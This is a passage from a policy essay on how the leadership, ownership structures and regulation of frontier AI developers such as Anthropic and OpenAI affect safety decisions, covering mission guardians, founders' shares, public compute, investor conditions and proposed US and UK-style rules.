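Chile's reform comes closest to isolating the effect of leadership, because it changed how public hospitals chose their chief executives but kept the hospitals public. Deaths fell by 8 percent, about as much as the 7.4 percent fall in accidents that Rose associated with a much more profitable year. Hospital deaths and accidents are too different to compare precisely, but the similar sizes give little support to the view that leaders are unimportant once a company's finances are known.

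The Chilean hospitals selected leaders for management ability, though, which isn't the same as safety judgement. Good management saves lives in a hospital because beds, staff and operating theatres are available when patients need them, but it might also help an AI company release a dangerous model on schedule. There is fairly good evidence that the choice of leader can affect safety, but these studies don't measure whether a leader with better safety judgement runs a safer company.

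### Why rare catastrophes are different

Researchers can study injuries, recalls and deaths in hospitals because they happen often. A catastrophe may never appear in the data, even if its probability has risen sharply. Suppose new owners buy 50 nuclear reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year, and run them for ten years. The chance that all 50 avoid a severe accident is about 95 percent, or about 86 percent if the new owners triple the risk. An investigator could learn almost nothing from a clean ten-year record about whether the risk had tripled.

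Hausman therefore had to use smaller events and assume that they rise and fall with the risk of disaster. That assumption can fail, as it did at BP, where an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from this kind of accident. Preventing falls and cuts requires different work from preventing an explosion, so a falling injury rate can hide neglect of explosion risks.

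Limited liability also gives owners less reason to prevent the worst accidents than to prevent shutdowns. Hausman therefore considers the private incentive inadequate, even in an industry where ordinary safety and profit went together.

The leader's own judgement may matter more for rare dangers than for frequent ones. An average hospital manager can learn from last year's deaths, and an average airline executive hears from insurers when claims rise. To prevent an accident of a kind that has never happened, a leader has to take a warning seriously without such evidence. Hospital studies may therefore understate how much safety judgement matters at a frontier developer, but this is an argument rather than a finding.

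Smaller AI incidents could provide earlier warning if developers reported them consistently. Airlines also had trouble reporting consistently. Rose found that large airlines reported more incidents after more profitable years, although their accidents didn't clearly increase. She warned that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents. An AI developer that searches hard for misbehaviour and publishes what it finds could likewise look more dangerous than one that doesn't search.

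## Remedies inside the company

A leader who takes an unfamiliar danger seriously may have to hold back a product that investors want. Some company rules stop investors from removing a leader for holding it back. Others let someone outside management stop a leader who ignores the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried both kinds of rules, and how well they work depends largely on who can remove whom.

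### Public benefit status and founders' shares

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance profit against the public purpose, so people harmed by a company's AI can't sue on those grounds. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted something more because this legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. The form therefore helps a careful board defend itself against investors who object to lost profit, but it doesn't force a careless board to change.

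Giving founders shares with extra votes weakens the premise that only people who keep raising money well can stay in charge. Anthropic planned such shares to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the company's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote. Their votes come from a single Class F share, held by a company they own, and issuing new shares can't dilute them. The founders decide by majority how to use the share. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses if the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. It carries no right to profits, so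 the founders can give away nearly all their wealth and keep control.

Investors often accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41 percent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. But Anthropic's founders got this protection after winning the competition for capital, so it keeps in place whatever kind of leader that competition favoured.

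### Two mission guardians

A mission guardian is a person or body that investors don't choose and that can override them for the sake of a stated mission. OpenAI's guardian is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that the foundation appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block any company action related to safety or security, and the company's directors must ignore investors' interests on those matters.

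Shareholders can't remove the Foundation's directors, who choose their own successors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the Foundation and could take it to court if it neglected its mission.

The Foundation's main weakness is that it has little independence from the company. All but one of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman was on both boards when OpenAI restructured in 2025. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said that Altman had selected the current board. The Foundation also holds a large stake in OpenAI, so blocking a profitable product could leave it with less money for its charitable work.

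Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is more independent of the company but has less direct power over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, four of seven according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

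But the trust can't veto a product. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence those decisions by choosing directors and giving advice.

One of the five trustee positions was vacant at the listing. The other four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be well qualified to judge whether a chief executive is honest, but they would probably need outside help to judge a disputed test of a model.

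### Foundation-owned companies

Charitable foundations have controlled large companies for decades. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds little more than a quarter of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, but about three-quarters of the votes, so the company can sell shares to the public without the foundation losing control. In 2025, the foundation used its power over who led the company for a commercial purpose. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to Eli Lilly in obesity drugs, and the foundation wanted faster change on the board than the directors did. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over.

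Bosch, the German engineering company, separates the right to profits from the right to vote. A charitable foundation owns about 94 percent of the company's shares but has no vote, while a trust casts about 93 percent of the votes and has almost no claim on the profits. The people who choose Bosch's leaders therefore gain little from higher profits. Bosch has no outside investors, but it has to fund its growth from its own profits and loans, which a frontier developer without another business can't do.

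Foundation ownership doesn't guarantee careful conduct either. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for negligent supervision, after the company supplied engine software that carmakers used to cheat emissions tests.

Fried and Reiter don't consider these companies good precedents for AI. Bosch has no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk's foundation wants much the same things as the other shareholders. An AI developer's guardian, however, might have to give up billions of dollars of other people's money.

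| Device | Who chooses the directors | What it can block | Who can remove the blocker | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Usually shareholders | Nothing by itself | – | None directly |
| Anthropic's founders' share | Founders choose three of seven | A takeover of the general vote by investors | Nobody, until enough founders leave | Fundraisers stay in charge |
| OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation chooses all | Major transactions and unsafe actions | Its own directors, or possibly a court | Fundraisers stay in charge; conduct depends on the leader |
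| Anthropic's trust | The trust chooses four of seven | Nothing directly | Apparently founders and employees together | Fundraisers stay in charge; conduct depends on the leader |
| Novo Nordisk | The foundation's votes decide most seats | Any ordinary shareholder decision | The foundation's own board | Fundraisers stay in charge |
| Bosch | Mostly the voting trust | Any ordinary shareholder decision | The voting trust's own members | The company needs outside investors |

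None of these devices changes which qualities win capital. They can only limit what happens to a company after someone has won it.

### Can investors still dismiss Anthropic's trust?

In 2023 they could. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the original terms allowed three kinds of agreement to change the arrangement:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
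- The trustees and the company's directors could do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees, although the size of the majority it needed would grow over time.

In May 2026, Fried and Reiter wrote that, as they understood it, a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. They called this power a "kill switch", though Anthropic hadn't published the full details. In October, shortly before the prospectus came out, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such power in the company's charter. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. If stockholders could still override the trust, that power had to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

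The listing then changed who could form a majority. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, so outside investors can't reach half, let alone a supermajority. The founders also have about 240 million ordinary shares each, which by a rough calculation together add another seven percentage points and would leave everyone else with about 43 percent. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, but their shares generally don't vote.

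Investors also lost the one board seat that holders of preferred shares filled before the listing. The general vote now fills all three seats that the trust doesn't, so the founders decide who gets them.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold a special class of shares that carry no right to profits and vote only on certain matters, which presumably include the trust's position. If he's right, the trust can still be overruled, but outside investors can no longer do it alone. How easily the founders could do it depends on the majorities required and on how freely employees vote.

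Accounts written before the listing, including Gioino's article about a mission that Wall Street could veto, are therefore out of date on this point. The trust is now safer from investors, but the founders it is supposed to oversee may be able to overrule it if enough of their staff agree.

Unlike the trust's share, the founders' share expires. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Ordinary shareholders would then have the whole general vote, and a supermajority of investors might again be able to dismiss the trust, depending on the terms at that time.

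### Staff and partners who want profits

Restraining shareholders may not be enough to preserve a company's social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, builds on a theory of how companies lose these commitments, a process the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but polluting process, and a bidder who plans to use it offers shareholders a high price. Even a small shareholder who dislikes pollution may sell, knowing that one refusal won't stop the deal. Directors who foresee this may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

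The usual defence is to move power from shareholders to a founder, a foundation or a protected board. The Harvard chapter argues that this overlooks "superstakeholders", meaning employees, suppliers and others with a large stake in future profits. They can influence the company without votes, because an AI developer depends on scarce researchers and on the computing resources of large technology companies. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, staff and Microsoft got him reinstated, although neither had a vote on the decision.

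Anthropic's partners can pressure it in similar ways. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner writes that $10 billion of conditional financing from Google remained after the listing. Other contracts set out which chip deliveries release money and what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that a supplier may hold these rights without having used them to pressure the company. Still, delaying a major model could reduce revenue just when Anthropic needs to meet a target.

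The chapter seems right about where the pressure comes from, but less convincing in its prediction that the drift will probably happen anyway. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 even though its employees and partners stood to lose money. Some shareholders also care about the mission, and a researcher who joined Anthropic because of AI's dangers might side with the trust against the founders. Much depends on whom the company hires and how it pays them. If employees can help overrule the trust, those choices matter even more than they did when the chapter came out.

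### Guardians who do too little or too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may give in to commercial pressure. Nobody can write a contract that rewards a guardian for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit well enough. A guardian with no reward for pursuing the mission may find it easier to go along with the founders and investors.

They add that guardians may instead do too much, because guardians don't bear the consequences of their decisions. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors. The directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

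In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. Unilever's market value fell by $20–26 billion over the following months, according to Gioino. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors had hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

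Fried and Reiter place OpenAI's 2023 crisis in the same category. The board put investors' money at risk and still failed to keep Altman out, and Fried and Reiter think the later departures of prominent researchers may have made OpenAI less safe.

The evidence is weaker than the comparison suggests. Unilever's shares also fell in early 2022 because investors disliked its attempt to buy a large consumer health business, so the boycott can't account for the whole loss. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the board had not fired Altman. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

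In both cases the guardians lost because somebody else controlled what they needed. Unilever could make a deal with the licensee, and OpenAI's staff could leave for a company with plenty of compute. The guardians had the formal power to start a fight but lacked the practical power to win it. The Harvard chapter makes a similar argument but recommends a different remedy, which is for companies to reduce the pressure from people with a stake in profits. Fried and Reiter expect future companies to let investors dismiss guardians, as Anthropic did in its original design.

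A kill switch protects investors but increases the risk to everyone else. Fried expects guardians to back down if investors strongly object. That would discourage a reckless boycott, but it would also discourage guardians from stopping a dangerous and very profitable model, which is the main reason for having a guardian at an AI company. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They also doubt that guardians at only one or two developers can do much good, since a developer without one could take the business they turn down.

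### A safety objection to a profitable release

Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month. Testers find that it can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards fail about one time in 50. The head of safety wants a three-month delay. The chief executive thinks the danger is smaller than the tests indicate, and a rival plans to release a similar model in three weeks.

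At OpenAI, the objection would go to senior executives first. If they overruled it, the head of safety could take it to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which could block the release without a shareholder vote. Blocking a release would be much less drastic than the board's decision to dismiss the chief executive in 2023. Employees would also have far less reason to leave over a delay costing about $3 billion than they had over the dismissal, which came just before a share sale.

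The committee can act only if it hears about the problem in time. Former directors doubted Altman's candour, and employees may hesitate to bypass their managers after the dismissals of October 2026. If the committee did block the model, Altman could appeal to the other Foundation directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board and would know what the delay would cost. Those directors could probably change the committee's membership. The attorneys general might object, but they are unlikely to do so within three weeks.

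At Anthropic, executives would also decide first, but no committee outside the company has a similar veto. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit could support the head of safety and report what they saw, but they couldn't stop the release.

The objection would have to reach the board. If all seven seats were filled and the other three directors supported the chief executive, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for the delay. In early October 2026, one of those four seats was vacant. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so a three-to-three vote would have allowed the model's release. The trust can replace a director who ignores its concerns, but finding a suitable person could easily take longer than three weeks.

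If the trust's directors won the vote, investors couldn't overturn it. The founders, with their employees' help, might try to overturn it by changing or ending the trust. That would be slow and very public, and some founders might side with the directors. Unless the vote was overturned, the chief executive would have to accept the delay or resign.

OpenAI therefore has the quicker way to stop a release, while Anthropic's trustees have fewer financial reasons to allow one. Founders' shares help most when the leader is already careful. If the chief executive wants a delay and investors don't, neither company's shareholders could force the release, and Anthropic's founders could hold out as long as they stayed united and could pay for compute.

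Formal powers may work differently in a real dispute. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every developer name the person who can stop a system, say when that power took effect and publish how often challenges have changed decisions. It also calls for evidence that someone has used the power or tested it under independent observation. In June 2026 Fried said that nobody had yet tested Anthropic's arrangement under pressure. Either company could run a case like this one as a drill and publish how long the objection took to reach someone who could stop the release.

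## Remedies through public money and law

Trusts and special shares leave a developer dependent on private money, and people inside the company can sometimes undo them. Governments could pay for the compute or pass rules that bind a developer whoever runs it. Large investors could also make safety a condition of their funding.

### Public computing facilities

Governments already pay for AI computing, but they spend much less than the leading developers. In 2023 a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing time and data. Anthropic spent at least $6 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026, so the proposed six-year budget would have covered less than three months of that spending. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion of public and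 private money for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The €20 billion is about a third of the purchase and lease payments that Anthropic alone has to make in the year after September 2026. California has set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but hasn't committed the money to build it.

Facilities of this size can't produce a rival to OpenAI or Anthropic, but they could help people outside the companies study how models fail, which would make developers' claims easier to check.

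A committee of scientists usually decides who gets time on a public machine, and it tends to favour applicants with strong publications and well-written proposals. Applicants still have to compete, but they don't have to promise anyone a profit. The committee would select for safety judgement only if it asked about risks and turned down some exciting projects because of the answers.

### A shared international project

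A government that wanted to build frontier models would need far more money. Belfield (2024) proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States and its allies train these models together with companies, in a few heavily protected facilities. The partners would start with a pilot, invest more if it went well and eventually bring in the remaining private projects. Access to scarce chips would be the main reason to join. Belfield argued that this project could be safer and more legitimate than one led by a technology giant or a single country.

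Belfield estimated that by 2030 a frontier training run could need a 5-gigawatt data centre and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments have spent that much before, as on the Apollo programme, which cost about $260 billion in 2020 prices. But Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of obligations by the end of 2030, and legislatures would have to approve a public project's budget year after year.

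James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, was a lawyer and former White House budget director who was good at persuading Congress to pay for Apollo. He too was a fundraiser, but he raised money from politicians rather than investors. In 1967 three astronauts died during a ground test when fire broke out in a capsule that NASA had filled with pure oxygen and too much flammable material. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather after engineers at a contractor had advised against it, and seven people died. NASA had no investors pressing for a return in either case, but it had promised politicians a schedule.

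International projects can choose leaders in different ways. The member states of CERN, the European physics laboratory, nearly always appoint a physicist to run it. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, got its first director-general through a diplomatic bargain in which Europe won the site in 2005 and Japan got to name the head. Japan chose Kaname Ikeda, who had trained as a nuclear engineer but was then its ambassador to Croatia. ITER later fell many years behind schedule, though its technical difficulty and the complicated division of work among members would have slowed the project under any leader.

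An AI project would probably resemble ITER more than CERN, because governments would care much more about who controlled the result. Political skill isn't obviously a better sign of safety judgement than skill with investors. A bad choice of leader would also do more harm in a single project, because no rival could offer an alternative. The main advantage of a single project is that its leader wouldn't have to worry about a competitor releasing a model in three weeks, at least if other countries stayed out of the race.

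In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object to the pursuit of endless growth as well as to who funds AI. They argue that an economy with that goal will produce dangerous AI, and want society to treat AI as a commons, a resource that people govern together. On that view, a public project racing for national growth would still have much of the same problem.

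### Investors who set conditions

Private investors do have enough money. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds have trillions of dollars exposed to frontier AI. They want these investors to ask each developer who can stop a system and who outside the company checks that decision, to publish which developers have answered, and to vote accordingly.

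A fund that sells its shares in protest probably won't achieve much. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that selling has too small an effect on a company's cost of capital to change its decisions, because other investors buy the shares. They recommend keeping the shares and voting them. At Anthropic, that wouldn't work either, because the founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote.

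Conditions on new funding are more promising. Google can already tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. A lender or investor could similarly contract to release each instalment only after an independent evaluator confirmed that it had full access to the company's models and incident records. This would favour leaders who can satisfy an evaluator, so raising capital would depend more on good judgement about safety.

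A condition on investment would work only if the developer couldn't easily get the money elsewhere. A company as keen for capital as Anthropic was when it turned to Gulf investors would presumably take an unconditional offer over a conditional one. The funds would therefore have to act together, but each would be tempted to drop the condition to get into a popular funding round.

### Rules that don't rely on a careful leader

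Requiring approval before release gives a regulator the final decision, as with medicines and airliners. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would require such approval for advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

A check at release comes too late to prevent accidents during training or testing, so Belfield suggested starting earlier. A company would first have to tell the government about a planned frontier training run. Later it would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do. Eventually it might need permission to begin.

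Approving models one at a time also misses some of the danger. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how users can make a system more capable without a better underlying model. They can give it more computing time to work on a problem, connect it to tools or combine it with secret data. A developer can't test every such combination in advance. The paper recommends adding rules for the organisation that supplies the models, among other measures.

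Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts bank regulation to do this. Banks need more capital when they hold riskier assets. Mehta would similarly require stronger safeguards as an AI system's potential for damage rises, including when the developer uses it only internally. One of the measures is

training compute × autonomy × reach

where autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. Suppose a model has a compute score of 100, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1, for a total of 8. If the company connects it to many more of its own systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the total becomes 40. The company would have to do more testing or restrict the model's access, although it hadn't trained anything new. The chief executive wouldn't need to notice the danger for the rule to apply. The inputs are estimates,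 though, and a company would have good reason to argue for low ones.

Mandatory audits and incident reports make it harder for a leader to hide a problem. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would have required a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

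The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also give verifiers a reason to be careful. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. But each developer would choose its own verifier, which might fear losing a large client. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead have developers pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its own verifier. They also want verifiers to be able to stop a training run or release, as a bank supervisor can freeze a product.

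Liability is different because it changes what investors want from a leader. In the earlier example of a venture fund, the bold plan paid the fund more but caused outsiders an average loss of $100 million. If the law required the company to insure itself against that loss, a fair premium would be about $100 million. The bold plan would then lose money, and the fund would have a selfish reason to back a cautious founder.

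The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Hashim and colleagues don't mention compulsory insurance in their account of the bill. Without it, liability would still do least to discourage disasters too big for a company to pay for.

### Duties for named executives

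British bank regulators check leaders directly. During the 2008 financial crisis, executives of failed banks could often say that a committee or somebody else was responsible for a bad decision. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in 2016. A bank can't appoint a chief executive, finance chief or head of risk until regulators have approved the person as "fit and proper", meaning honest, competent and financially sound. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. If something goes wrong in one of those areas, the regulator can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

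In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system before it was ready, and many couldn't use their accounts. The regulator later fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 because he hadn't properly checked a supplier's assurances of its own readiness. Under a similar rule for AI, an executive who accepted a thin safety report before a release could also be personally liable.

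Regulators have also acted against a chief executive, Jes Staley of Barclays. In 2018 they fined him about £640,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job. In 2023, after he had left Barclays, they banned him from senior posts in finance over a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban two years later.

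The evidence that the regime changes behaviour is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 review by one of the two regulators, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect. But firms may be reluctant to criticise it to their supervisor, and regulators tightened many other rules after the crisis, which could also explain any improvement.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, 2021) offers better evidence that personal exposure matters. It studies nineteenth-century bankers in New England, where changes in marriage law protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The changes applied to new marriages, so bankers who married later had less to lose if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more, broke more lending rules and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. Small local banks differ greatly from AI developers,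 but the study compares people in the same job with different amounts at stake, which surveys of the British regime can't do.

Aviation regulators in the UK and the EU require each airline to name an accountable manager, usually its chief executive. This person must have the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for its operations and carry them out to the required standard. The person who controls the money therefore can't leave safety to a department without a budget. Airlines in the US have a similar post, which the FAA extended to aircraft manufacturers in 2024. Accident rates fell for decades both before and after regulators introduced the role, so it's unclear from the trend how much the role helped.

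For a frontier developer, the most useful part of these systems might be a duty to give written reasons for overruling a safety objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose such a record for every consequential decision. They also warn that people who fear punishment may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. To avoid this, they propose judging how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out. The British test of reasonable steps works similarly.

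A fitness test is less likely to find leaders with good safety judgement. Under Britain's earlier rules, the regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital. Regulators can learn from such failures to check experience better, but they would find it much harder to tell in an interview whether someone would stop selling a profitable model. Personal duties probably affect leaders' behaviour in office more than they affect who is chosen.

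A government could also abuse the power to reject a chief executive. If the government had held a veto over Anthropic's leaders during the dispute over the Pentagon's terms, it could have put far more pressure on them. The power would need to rest with an independent regulator whose decisions could be appealed quickly in court.

### American law in December 2026

States have passed the only binding American laws written for frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe what these laws require.

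| Law or bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
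| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill, not passed | Outside verifiers and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability |

The three state laws don't test whether a leader is fit to run a developer. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closest to naming responsible people, because it required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior staff to ensure compliance. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. The July text of FRONTIER required "internal governance practices" to carry out the company's safety framework but left the choice of executives to the company. Published accounts of MONITOR and SAFE mention no fitness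 test either.

SAFE would still limit a leader's freedom more than the other two bills. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. The government could also cap how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could go further, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

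Recent proposals in Congress would leave states more power to regulate AI developers than earlier ones. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Their July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covered. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

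Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The most far-reaching proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

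The White House has moved faster. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A later administration could drop this demand more easily than it could repeal a law.

### Would the rules protect incumbents or slow useful work?

Complying with rules costs money, and the richest companies can pay most easily. Suppose that audits, evaluators and paperwork cost a developer $50 million a year, or $150 million over three years. That would be 15 percent of a three-year AI budget of $1 billion, but only 1.5 percent of a $10 billion budget. These costs would also increase the capital a new company needs to reach the frontier, which would make fundraising skill slightly more valuable.

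The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte defended FRONTIER in a statement, saying it applied only to companies making substantial investments in AI. FRONTIER's strictest duties began at $10 billion of spending, where the cost in this example is small. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that scaled rules and shared supervisors would narrow the gap but not close it, and add that the companies under supervision must not write the rules. Exempting small companies also carries a risk, since a cheap model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous.

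The cost of compute already gives incumbents a large advantage, so an extra 1 or 2 percent in costs is unlikely to decide who competes. A licensing system could do more harm if regulators came to trust familiar companies and kept asking newcomers for more evidence. Clear published tests and deadlines for decisions would help with that.

Delay is a more serious objection. A model held back for six months might have helped researchers find a drug or engineers fix a security flaw. Regulators tend to be blamed more for an accident they allowed than for a useful product they delayed, so they may become too cautious. In Britain, complaints about slow approvals of senior managers led the government to propose in 2025 that regulators decide within two months instead of three.

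Time limits can reduce the harm from a mistaken order. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a provisional order to suspend a model would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the government made a new finding of danger. The government would have had to justify the order at a hearing. Outside checks might even speed up some uses of AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a hospital or bank can adopt AI sooner if it can show who tested the system and who had the power to stop it.

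Supporters of regulation worry about a different delay. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. By then, developers would have trained and released several more generations of models largely on their own leaders' judgement.
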